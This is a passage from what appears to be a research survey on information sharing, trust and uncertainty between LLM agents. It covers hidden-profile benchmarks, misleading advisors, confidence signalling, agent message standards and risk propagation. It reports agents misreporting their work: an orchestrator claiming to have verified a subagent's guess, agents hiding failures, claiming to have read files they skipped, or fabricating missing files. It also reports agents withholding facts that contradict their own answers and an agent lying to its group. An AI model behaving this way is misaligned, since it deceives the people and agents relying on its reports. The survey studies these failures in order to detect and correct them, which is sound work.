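Once all the facts were in the conversation, the agents nearly always chose correctly, so the main problem was sharing them. The improvements may be smaller than they look, though, because the figures for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low for a mostly random sample. GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0% on all 65. The other methods still beat those averages, except for the summaries with GPT-4.1.

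The instructions may also have discouraged sharing. The standard prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that others might have different information. Mentioning this raised GPT-4.1's score on the three original tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling agents to share everything raised it to 46.7%. That is still far below 73.3%, even though the agents had 15 rounds to mention a single private fact.

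Some agents keep back their disagreement as well as their facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with the answers they gave in a private query. Let $c$ be how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and $a$ how often it then gives that answer in private too. Let $\gamma$ be how much more often open disagreement moves agents to the right answer than away from it. In their model, a small correct minority grows only if

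$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the limit is about 0.55, so a group can recover even if its members hide their disagreement half the time. In experiments with nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. Instructing agents to answer honestly made them hide their disagreement less and made discussion more helpful.

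Honest answers were not enough for every group. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, only one of four models improved, because the other three were already stating theirs. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that didn't, so an agent can mislead its group even if everything it says is true.

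### Choosing who speaks next

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that decides after each message what the group needs to hear and from whom. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and an estimate of whether the last message added anything new to choose one of four requests. The table describes the version that follows fixed rules.

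| State of the discussion | Request | Agent that speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, but with little new evidence | Test the leading option | The one that disagrees most with the group |
| Strong disagreement | Explain the disagreement | The one that disagrees most with the group |
| Repetitive or uninformative | Give a new fact | The one that has spoken least |
| Anything else | Give a short piece of evidence | The one that has spoken least |

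On HiddenBench, groups averaged 26% across 12 models when the agents simply took turns, and 83% with this controller. Single agents with all the facts averaged about 70%. A group can do better because a single agent may overlook a fact in a long list, while a group discusses the facts a few at a time. The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks about travel plans, where the best controller raised the average from 50% to 67%.

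Much of the improvement probably comes from asking agents for their facts. Consilience prompts agents to share relevant evidence and say which options it rules out, whereas the groups that took turns seem to have used HiddenBench's original prompt. Babu and colleagues tested the requests by removing one at a time. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points when they removed the request for a short piece of evidence and by 3.8 when they removed the request for a new fact. Removing the request to explain disagreements made no difference on average. Their method for choosing the speaker was also barely better than taking turns.

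The framework's statistical guarantee covers only how close each step is to the best available one on the controller's own measure of a good discussion. It doesn't guarantee that the group's answer is right. Checking a step also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to try every permitted request and see how the agents respond.

### What more scepticism would cost

Anthropic argues that its two experiments show opposite failures. In one, the listener trusts a bad source too much, and in the other, the group trusts a lone dissenter too little. Making agents more sceptical in general would fix the first failure but worsen the second.

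The hosting example shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent counts its own facts in full and multiplies every fact from a colleague by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If all four agents post their private facts, each scores North at 3 and South at $2 + 3w$, so they choose correctly only if $w > 1/3$. Now suppose that there are no private facts, so North is better, but one agent posts seven invented advantages of South. The others score South at $1 + 7w$ and reject it only if $w < 2/7$. No single weight works in both cases, but giving the liar a weight of 0 and everyone else a weight of 1 does.

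HiddenBench suggests that the conflict is less general than this. Its agents readily used their colleagues' facts once they had them, so excessive scepticism wasn't holding them back. An agent can also doubt a shared conclusion without doubting anyone's facts. The lying scout's report contradicts what other scouts have seen, but the record of South's outages contradicts nothing the other agents know. An agent that looks for conflicts between facts, and ignores how many colleagues favour each option, could reject the scout's report and accept the outage record. The difficulty remains when a single source reports something nobody else can check, as many subagents do.

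Telling agents to disagree is a cruder remedy. When Li and colleagues gave one of four agents an adversarial role, accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Robinson and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly. Agents running on six recent models had to find a safe download among websites with real malware, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or decide which of four code changes to merge. GPT-5 acted as an outside advisor that had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. The table shows the success rates implied by the average changes Robinson and colleagues report.

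| | Misleading advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| A running estimate of the advisor's value | 67% | 74% |

The warning raised performance by 18 points with the misleading advisor and lowered it by 16 with the helpful one, much as Anthropic's argument predicts. The best policy depends on what share of advisors mislead. On these averages, if fewer than about a third of an agent's advisors are malicious, it does better by following all advice than by ignoring it. The threshold would be lower if a bad outcome, such as installing a virus, did more harm than missing good advice.

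The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the helpful advisor's recommended actions at 0.54 on average and the misleading advisor's at −0.47. The method in the third row of the table uses this ability. One call to the model extracts the action the advisor recommends, a second rates that action without access to the advisor's wording, and a third chooses an action independently. A formula then updates $\lambda$, the advisor's estimated value, which starts at 1/2. When the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$, the agent's estimated chance of succeeding alone.

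With the settings in the experiment, one piece of advice with a positive rating $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v^2}{4}$$

An agent with $\tau = 0.7$ therefore follows a first piece of advice only if it rates the action above 0.89. If every piece of advice earns the average rating of 0.54, the advisor needs four pieces to pass 0.7. But two of the three types of task involved only one decision, so even a helpful advisor had little chance to earn trust. This probably explains why the agents ended up close to the 71% they reached without advice, whichever advisor they had. The method protected them mainly by making them ignore advice. Testing whether it can distinguish a good advisor from a bad one would require longer relationships.

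### Reputation between agents

Anthropic proposes that agents need something like the institutions that help people decide how much to trust a source. People who lie risk their reputations, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and in peer review, an author's claims can be weighed against a reviewer's objections. Anthropic tried a form of peer review by having 45 agents check each other's findings as they searched for software vulnerabilities, but it does not report how much the reviews helped.

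Vigilance among people is useful partly because it deters lying. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people are honest largely because their listeners are on guard. A speaker who expects to deal with the same people again may lose more from a damaged reputation than they would gain from a lie. A subagent that writes one report and then ends has no future dealings that a lie could harm, and its operator can copy it or give it a new role at any time. Deterrence would have to work on whoever trains or deploys the agent, for example if customers stopped using a model whose reports often turned out to be false.

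A track record can help the reader even if it deters nobody. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, when Claude Opus 5 admitted no gap in its report, the chance that the review was complete was at most 52%, compared with at most 23% for GPT-5.6-luna. An orchestrator with these numbers should check GPT-5.6-luna's reports first, though neither model's reports are reliable enough to go unchecked. The record would have to be specific to one kind of task, since an agent that reviews files badly may still be good at arithmetic.

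Someone also has to find out which reports were true. Scoring agents by how often their colleagues agree with them would be easier, and it would have worked for the scouts, but in the hosting example it would lower the score of the first agent to argue for South. The next time that agent had a fact nobody else knew, its colleagues would have even less reason to listen.

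## Messages that state confidence, evidence and source

A reader can learn from an agent's track record how often it is right, but not which of its messages to doubt. The reader can learn that from a message only if the agent states its doubts along with its conclusion. Agents often leave out their doubts, and many message formats have no place for them.

### How doubt disappears at a handoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another it is nearly undecided, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the next agent can't tell from the query which case it was. Shi and colleagues call it confidence laundering when an uncertain decision turns into a well-formed query, answer or data field that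 later agents trust more than they should.

In ordinary language, a writer can avoid this by being vague, as in the earlier example of a fault "somewhere in the payments module". If the message format requires a function name, the agent has to pick one, and a reader who assumes the agent is following the maxim of quality will conclude that it had evidence for that function.

The loss matters when a doubtful decision would have been worth checking. Suppose nine in ten queries are confident and one in ten is a near-tie. A wrong query wastes 30 minutes, and checking one takes six. An agent that knows these proportions, but not which kind of query it has received, should think the query has an 89% chance of being right. The expected waste is 3.3 minutes, so checking isn't worth it. If the query came with the sender's probabilities, and those were accurate, the agent would check only the near-ties,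 and the average time lost would fall to about two minutes.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much of a sender's uncertainty different messages preserve. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used a web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on several facts. They ran the model 20 times per question and labelled it uncertain on that question if its answers varied widely in meaning. Another program then tried to identify the uncertain cases from what the model passed on. AUROC in the table is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

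| What the model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions were highly uncertain by the strict definition in the paper's appendix. If the comparison used that definition, a program that always guessed "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the verbal description and more accurate than the score. The test also didn't measure whether detecting the doubt led readers to better decisions, only whether they could detect it.

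### Norms in older agent languages

Designers of earlier software agents tried to define what a sender must believe before sending a message. In *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System*, Monz traces this approach to Grice, whose principles both KQML and the FIPA language used.

In the FIPA standard, the basic message for passing on a fact is "inform". FIPA (2002) allows agent $i$ to inform agent $j$ of a proposition $\varphi$ only if

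$$B_i\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\big(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \,\vee\, \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi\big)$$

The first part requires the sender to believe $\varphi$, much like the maxim of quality. The second part forbids sending the message if the sender thinks the receiver already believes $\varphi$ or its opposite, or leans toward either. This resembles the half of the maxim of quantity that warns against saying too much, but it doesn't require the sender to find out what the receiver knows. The sender must also intend the receiver to believe $\varphi$.

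The receiver may conclude only that the sender believes $\varphi$ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether it accepts $\varphi$ depends on how much it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. FIPA thus separated understanding a message from believing it, as Sperber and colleagues later did for people.

KQML's equivalent message, "tell", has a different second condition. According to Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know about it. An agent therefore can't volunteer anything, so a coder that noticed missed sepsis cases outside its own module would have had to wait to be asked. Labrou and Finin suggest adding a "proactive-tell" message, which requires only that the sender believe the content.

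Monz added a condition for the maxim of manner. Suppose there are two test servers and an agent writes "The test server is down". Under this condition, the agent may send the message only if it knows that everyone already knows whether the other server is down. The second reading is then either already known or clearly false, so the message can't mislead. If agents treat the condition as a default that they can break, that guarantee no longer holds, and a hearer who assumes the speaker is following the rules may choose the wrong server.

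The FIPA standard also includes a "failure" message, which an agent sends to report that it tried an action but did not complete it, and to explain why. The standard's example is a file that could not be opened, with the error message "No such file". The agents that Guo and colleagues tested often hid this kind of failure.

The other part covers relayed messages. If one agent asks another to pass on a fact as its own statement, the relaying agent must believe the fact. Otherwise it can report only that the original sender wants to make the statement. When the Claude orchestrator told a researcher "I verified this myself" about its subagent's guess, it presented the guess as its own finding when it was justified only in attributing it to the subagent. "The subagent guesses that these came from Opus 4.7" would have conveyed both the uncertainty and the source.

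These rules had a serious weakness, which Singh had pointed out by 1998. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. Suppose an agent sends "It is raining". Its code may contain no list of beliefs, and even if it does, another designer's agent may use such a list differently, so no observer can tell whether the agent followed the rule. In the 2018 course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh still called compliance impossible under such definitions.

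The second condition can also block useful messages. After a negotiation, an agent may want to write "So the price is $5" to close the deal, but FIPA doesn't allow this if the agent believes the other side already knows the price.

Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A seller that quotes a price commits to honouring it for a set time, and anyone can see whether it does. Similarly, an agent that reports "The login tests pass" would commit to the claim that a named command, run on a named version of the code, will show no failures. The reader could check this by running the command, without needing to know what the sender believes.

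### Numbers and weighted votes

The simplest way to express doubt is to attach a probability to the answer. The reader can compare it with how bad a mistake would be, as in the search example, or use it to weigh conflicting answers. In a confidence-weighted debate, answers from more confident agents count for more.

Suppose one agent answers A with 90% confidence, and two others answer B with 60% confidence each. These are the only options, the agents worked independently, and they are calibrated, so that 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are right. With both options equally likely at the start, the odds multiply:

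$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

A has an 80% probability of being right, even though a majority chose B. Weighting could therefore help a lone correct agent prevail, which seldom happens in ordinary debates. But if the first agent is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, its factor drops from 9 to 1.5, and B is the better choice. The weighted vote beats the majority here only if the agent's answers at that stated confidence are right more than 69% of the time.

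Having a program do this calculation is safer than leaving it to the debating agents. Hussain and Nielbo found that stating a wrong answer with great certainty made it less persuasive to other models, so an agent that reads "99% sure" may not give the answer more weight.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that a reader has to know what an uncertainty signal is about, whose uncertainty it expresses, and what decision it is meant to guide. If a subagent reports a bug with "confidence: 0.8", the number could be the chance that the subagent found the right cause, that its search was thorough, or that the proposed repair is safe to deploy. An orchestrator that mistakes confidence in the cause for confidence in the repair might release a harmful change.

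### Doubt in words

Words can convey the reason for a doubt as well as its strength. A reader can learn what to try next from "Probably session.py, but I couldn't reproduce the failure", but not from "70%". This may be why the verbal description preserved more of the sender's uncertainty than the score did in the HotpotQA test.

A comparison by the same group makes the advantage look less certain. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four existing methods for carrying uncertainty through a task. One of them, AUQ, keeps the model's stated confidence and its explanation in memory and has the model reconsider when its confidence is low. The other three calculate an uncertainty score for the whole task and have the model reconsider once after seeing it. Across four sets of questions and two models, AUQ gave the best answers in four of the eight comparisons, and a score-based method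 did in the other four. AUQ's clearest win was on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B, where it scored 51% and the best score-based method scored 46%. AUQ also often used more tokens. On yes/no questions with that model, it used about 4,700 tokens per question, while the others used between 1,600 and 4,500.

Hedges also get lost easily. In Yang and colleagues' case of missing sound, "might not be receiving audio" became a plain statement one step later. Leaving out an optional hedge can suggest confidence, just as an empty list of failed tests can suggest that every test passed. A required field with "not assessed" as an option would prevent this.

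### Alternatives and internal states

A message can also list the answers its writer considered and rejected. In Shi and colleagues' method, LProp, agents send such a list with a probability for each answer. They also send data from the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Shi and colleagues call this data latent uncertainty, because it can preserve uncertainty that is missing from the model's text.

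In one of their tests, they split a passage into three parts. The source reads the first part and rates the two possible answers to a question, "yes" and "no". The receiver then gets the second and third parts in turn, but never sees the first. For each answer, the source sends a probability and 64 numbers that summarise its internal state. A small trained network updates the probabilities as new text arrives. In simplified form, the new weight of answer $i$ is

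$$w_i \;\propto\; \big[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,p_i\big]\,e^{\rho_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the inherited probability, $p_i$ is the probability based on the new text, $\alpha$ sets how much the new text counts, and $\rho_i$ raises or lowers an answer according to the internal data and the new evidence.

One recorded case shows why the rejected answers matter. On a statistics question with four options, the source gave D a probability of 92% and B, the correct answer, 5%. B rose to 77% after the receiver processed a separately written solution, and to 87% after a check of that solution. A message containing only "D" would have given the receiver no reason to consider B.

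Shi and colleagues then varied what the source sent. The table gives the share of correct answers with Qwen3-8B, calculated from their counts.

| What the receiver got from the source | Questions on a passage | Questions with retrieved facts | Maths | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Answer before the new evidence) | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities, combined by a weighted formula | 76.6% | 65.8% | 90.1% | 47.9% |
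| Probabilities, with a trained receiver | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| A summary of the source's evidence, up to 128 tokens | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and internal states (LProp) | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

The weighted formula resembles the confidence-weighted vote, applied to the source and the new evidence. Outside the passage questions, it brought almost no improvement. Telling the receiver what evidence the source had seen helped much more than telling it how confident the source was.

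LProp did best on all four tests, but the short summary came close. Over all 2,306 questions, LProp got 126 more right than the trained receiver that had only probabilities, and the summary got 91 more. The summary may have been at a disadvantage, because Shi and colleagues don't list it among the variants retrained for their own kind of input. No row leaves out the source entirely, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement over the first row came from the new evidence alone.

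For most agents, a summary is also the only practical choice. LProp needs access to the model's internal state, which developers of closed models don't usually offer. A receiver trained for one model can't read the states of another, and neither can a person. In these tests, the source and receiver always ran on the same model, which had seven or eight billion parameters. LProp's advantage is that it used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average, although that count leaves out the work of extracting and storing the states.

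LProp also cannot recover an answer that the source did not list. On the open-ended questions, where the source's list came from four attempts, LProp corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the internal data with random numbers, accuracy on the questions with retrieved facts fell to 58%, below the 65% from before the new evidence. The receiver had learned to rely on the data and had no way to detect that they were meaningless.

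### Claims with their evidence and source

If evidence is more useful to the reader than a probability alone, messages should include it in a form the reader can check. A claim-and-evidence record pairs each claim with the observation behind it and a pointer to that observation's source, such as a line in a file, a log entry, or a command with its output.

Source pointers also help a reader avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, agents encountered several articles that all traced back to one fabricator. If every message had named the original source, a program could have grouped those articles and counted them once. The same applies when one agent in a debate copies another's answer.

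Current protocols let developers decide whether and how messages state confidence, evidence and source. In version 0.3 of Agent2Agent, from 2025, a message consists mainly of identifiers, a sender role and a list of parts that hold text, files or structured data. It has no standard field for confidence, evidence or source. Developers can add them in a free-form metadata field or define an extension, but agents from different companies can use these additions only if the companies have agreed on what they mean. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend a field for the origin of information, which would fill part of this gap.

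In the earlier delegation example, the orchestrator asked a subagent why users could not log in after resetting their passwords. An ordinary reply would be, "The login failures come from the session check at line 88 of session.py." The table shows how the same reply might look with its confidence, evidence and source made explicit.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Line 88 of session.py rejects valid logins after a password reset. |
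| Basis | Inferred from the code and logs. I did not reproduce the failure. |
| Confidence | 60% that this line is the cause |
| Evidence | Line 88 changed between releases 2.2 and 2.3. The server log shows eight rejected logins right after a reset. |
| Source | Comparison of the two releases; server log, entries 4102–4109. I read both directly. |
| Alternatives | 30%: the email service sends outdated reset links. I did not check this because another subagent is working on it. |
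| Not done | I did not try a reset on the test server, because I could not create an account there. |
| Next check | Restore the old line 88 on the test server and reset a password. |

The short reply suggests that the subagent had confirmed the cause. The explicit reply shows that it hadn't, so the orchestrator can decide what to do next. If repairing the wrong line would waste 30 minutes, acting now would waste 12 minutes on average, so a five-minute test is worth running first. If the other subagent then reports that the reset links are fine, the orchestrator can rule them out as the cause and raise its confidence in line 88 to about 86% (0.6 out of the remaining 0.7).

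The "Source" field matters again when the orchestrator reports to the user. Under FIPA's rule for relayed messages, the orchestrator should either check the claim and adopt it, or attribute it to the subagent and leave the 60% unchanged.

The explicit version has well over 100 words, compared with 13 in the short one, so it would be too long for routine results. An agent could reserve it for claims where a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers have tested parts of this format, such as probabilities and evidence summaries, but a fair test of the whole format would mean giving orchestrators the same findings in both versions and comparing the finished work. Agents should also be allowed to answer "none" or "unknown" in every field, because rigid formats can lead them to hide failures.

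### Whether an overclaiming agent can be trusted to state its doubts

An agent that falsely reports having read ten files could just as easily claim to be 95% sure of its findings, in which case a confidence field would make its reports more persuasive without making them more reliable.

Stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in small models. AUQ relies on it, and Shi and colleagues measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 on the four tests. With Mistral-7B, it was between 0.37 and 0.42 on three of them, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to give higher confidence to its wrong answers. On the passage questions, keeping only the half of Mistral's answers with the highest confidence lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 62.7%. Qwen got 89% of the maths questions right overall, but only 84% in the tenth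 of its answers with the highest confidence, though that tenth contains just 32 answers.

If an agent is overconfident by a consistent amount, a reader with a record of its past answers can easily correct for it, for example by treating its "90%" as 70%. In the same paper, Shi and colleagues fitted a simple correction like this to several uncertainty measures, using just over 100 scored answers for each. But the correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so if an agent is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the reader still can't tell which to check.

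A system can also estimate an agent's doubt without asking it. One method, semantic entropy, runs the agent several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. With ten runs per question, it reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.83 in three tests by Shi and colleagues. A program trained to read the model's internal state reached 0.72 to 0.90 on the same answers. The models' behaviour and internal states therefore both contained usable signs of doubt. These methods detect uncertain answers but not false reports of work. An agent that skips most of a review and claims to have finished it may do the same in all ten runs, and the lack of variation would make the claim look certain.

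Training might make agents' stated confidence more accurate. Suppose a grader knows the right answers and penalises an agent by the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time expects a penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.33 if it states 90%. This gives the agent an incentive to be honest, which a grader that rewards reports for looking complete does not. The method works only on tasks where the grader can find out the right answer.

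Checkable evidence depends less on the agent's honesty. Suppose a subagent opened six of ten files but lists all ten as read, with a quoted line from each. If the orchestrator checks the quotes in two files chosen at random, it has a two-in-three chance of picking at least one that the subagent never opened, and with three files the chance is five in six. An invented quote might be plausible, but it would rarely match the file exactly. A model can also check a full work record, as GPT-6 Astra did for Yang and colleagues.

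It is better still if the software that runs the agent supplies the evidence instead of the agent. The software can attach the commands, their outputs and the list of opened files, as Smyth and colleagues did when they reconstructed what agents had read. In the password example, a program could fill in the log entries and label them as log entries, and the subagent would add only its interpretation. This also guards against agents writing a missing file themselves, which Guo and colleagues observed, because the log would show which agent created the file and when.

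Evidence can be genuine and still not support the claim. In the service-deadline trials, a reader could have used a record to spot a late result, but only by comparing the times. A record is also limited to what its writer saw. If a subagent's log entries came from another agent's summary, its stated confidence of 60% may not account for mistakes in that summary, and the orchestrator would have to estimate that risk using information that isn't in the message.

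## Estimating how much error an agent has inherited

An agent's confidence usually covers its own step but not the quality of what it read. Suppose an analyst agent divides two figures from a researcher's message and is 95% sure of the division. If there is an independent 30% chance that one of the figures is wrong, the result has only a 66.5% chance of being right (0.95 × 0.70). The analyst's confidence in its arithmetic is justified, but it has taken the figures on trust, as the analyst in the financial pipeline did with the planted cost figure.

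### Tracing risk from message to message

*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a directed graph. Each output is a node, and its parents are the outputs its agent read before writing it. An arrow leads from each parent to the new output. An agent that writes again gets a new node, so arrows always point forward in time, even in a debate. A pipeline becomes a chain, and an orchestrator that reads three reports becomes a node with three arrows leading into it.

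The method then needs two kinds of number. The local uncertainty $u_v$ is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own in output $v$, whatever the quality of its inputs. The system gets it by asking the agent how sure it is, or from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. The acceptance $\alpha_{pv}$ is the chance that the agent takes over the content of parent $p$ if that content is wrong. If $r_p$ is the parent's total risk, the risk of output $v$ is

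$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{p \in \mathrm{Pa}(v)}(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(v)$ is the set of parents. The output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and no wrong message gets through. Statisticians call this a noisy-OR rule: any one cause is enough to produce the error (the "or"), but each cause takes effect only some of the time (the "noise"). Multiplying the terms assumes that the causes are independent.

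Suppose an agent has a local uncertainty of 0.1 and reads two messages. The first has a risk of 0.4 and the agent accepts it at 0.9, so it contributes 0.36. The second has a risk of 0.2 and an acceptance of 0.5, so it contributes 0.10. The total is

$$r_v = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.64 \times 0.90 \approx 0.48$$

An agent that is 90% sure of its own step therefore has a nearly even chance of being wrong. If it had rejected both messages, its risk of error would have stayed at 10%.

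Liu and colleagues give a real case from a set of school maths problems. Four painters work on a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked, which is 189. Three specialist agents replied, and a summarizer chose between their replies.

| Agent | Answer | Its own uncertainty | Acceptance by the summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
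| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Summarizer | 47.25 | 0.10 | |

The maths and science agents had both divided by four without justification, and the summarizer followed them. The summarizer's own uncertainty was 0.10, but the rule gives 0.469. In a second case, about penguins, the critic in a pipeline misread a correct plan and rated its own uncertainty at 0.75. The next two agents adopted the misreading, and the last one was 90% sure of its answer. The rule gave that answer a risk of 0.738, which still reflected the critic's uncertainty two handoffs later.

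*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had applied the noisy-OR rule to agents shortly before. Its method estimates each agent's risk from the question, the agents' assigned roles and who can message whom, before any agent has written anything. The method could help a designer choose a team, but it can't flag a particular message.

### What the gains consist of

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on maths, medical and programming questions, using teams of four agents in three arrangements, and measured how well the estimates separated wrong final answers from right ones. With three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the rule did better than the last agent's own uncertainty in 52 of 54 comparisons, and the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.67. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it did better in 15 of 18. The estimates are useful for deciding what to check first, but when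 a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the right answer still gets the higher error estimate about a third of the time.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 47.58% for intermediate agents, is harder to interpret. The gain is in a score that measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards the most uncertain outputs first. One comparison, in which the score rose from 0.045 to 0.209, raised the average with a gain of 361%. The median gain was about 17%.

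Acceptance contributed little to these results. Liu and colleagues ran one model with every acceptance set to 1, as if agents believed everything they read. Across nine comparisons, the average AUROC was 0.565 for the last agent's stated uncertainty, 0.653 for the rule with full acceptance and 0.664 for the rule with the reported acceptances. Adding the parents' uncertainty in full therefore produced nearly nine tenths of the gain.

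Some of that gain may come from the difficulty of the question rather than from inherited error. When a question is hard, every agent is likely to be unsure, so the parents' uncertainty helps predict a wrong answer even if the last agent ignored their messages. To check this, a researcher could replace the parents' uncertainty with the uncertainty of other agents that answered the same question but whose messages the last agent never saw. If the gain stayed the same, the rule would be measuring difficulty, not inherited error.

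Both of the paper's measures also depend only on the order of the estimates, so the 0.48 in the example is better read as a reason to check that output before one rated 0.2 than as a 48% chance of error.

### When the reader corrects the writer

In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) object that under the noisy-OR rule a riskier sender can never lower the reader's risk. Readers sometimes find and fix errors, as agents did with many claims in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied. The rule allows for this only in part, because a reader that rejects a bad message can end up with a lower risk than the sender, but never below its own local uncertainty.

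The rule also goes wrong when a reader rejects a correct message. The summarizer in the painters example accepted the code agent's correct answer at only 0.30. If it had accepted that answer at 0.90 and changed nothing else, its estimated risk would have risen from 0.469 to 0.486.

Ganguly and colleagues' alternative, IE-Prop, gives every exchange two possible effects on the reader's risk, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, so that effects can be added and can be positive or negative. With $b_v$ as the reader's own log-odds of error and $\sigma$ as the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the estimate is

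$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Big(b_v + \sum_{p}\big[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + \hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\delta^{(0)}$ is the effect if the sender was right, $\delta^{(1)}$ is the effect if it was wrong, and the sender's estimated risk $\hat r_p$ determines how much weight each gets. A small network computes both effects from the question and the two agents' roles and messages.

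Suppose a reviewer with a local risk of 10% replaces a figure it received. If the figure was right, replacing it was a mistake, so let $\delta^{(0)} = 2$. If the figure was wrong, the reviewer probably fixed it, so let $\delta^{(1)} = -1$. The table compares the two methods, with an acceptance of 0.1 for the noisy-OR rule.

| Risk of the sender's figure | Reviewer's risk, noisy-OR | Reviewer's risk, IE-Prop |
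|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |

Training the network requires runs in which every agent's answer is already marked right or wrong. The method also can't produce an estimate for an exchange until the reader replies, and Ganguly and colleagues apply it only to completed runs.

On maths and medical questions, IE-Prop separated wrong answers from right ones better than the version of PropUQ-MAS it was tested against in 42 of 54 comparisons, with an average advantage of about 0.06 in AUROC. Almost all of that advantage came from models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. With the 4-billion-parameter model, each method did better in nine of 18 comparisons. Very small models sometimes give higher confidence to their wrong answers, and a trained method like IE-Prop can learn to reverse that signal, while a fixed formula like PropUQ-MAS passes it on. IE-Prop also lost most of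 its advantage on a type of question it hadn't been trained on. In seven of nine such tests, the difference from PropUQ-MAS was too small to distinguish from zero.

It is also unclear whether the network's two effects represent correction and contagion, as intended. Ganguly and colleagues gave the model correct information about which senders had been right, so that it could use the matching effect each time. Compared with giving it the opposite information, this made the estimates much better in chains but much worse in teams with a summarizer. Additional training made the effects match their labels but barely changed the accuracy of the ordinary estimates. The method can therefore predict errors without separating correction from contagion.

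Some evidence supports the simpler rule's pessimism. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared models whose peers were unanimous with models whose peers disagreed. Unanimously wrong peers increased how often models abandoned correct answers much more than unanimously right peers increased how often models corrected wrong ones. Messages can help correct a model's errors, but this result suggests that they introduce errors more easily.

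### One score for the whole team

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, give a single score to the whole run. Their method starts from the log-probability of each response, $c$, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. It is always negative, and a value closer to zero means more confidence. When agent $i$ revises its answer after reading its peers, its running confidence $\bar c_i$ changes to

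$$\bar c_i^{\text{ new}} = (1-w)\,\bar c_i + w\,c_i, \qquad w = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar c_j-\bar c_i}{\bar c_i}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the log-probability of the new response and $j$ runs over the peers. If the peers were as confident as the agent, $w$ is 1/2. If they were less confident, $w$ is smaller and the earlier value counts for more. The team's uncertainty is the average running confidence over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed.

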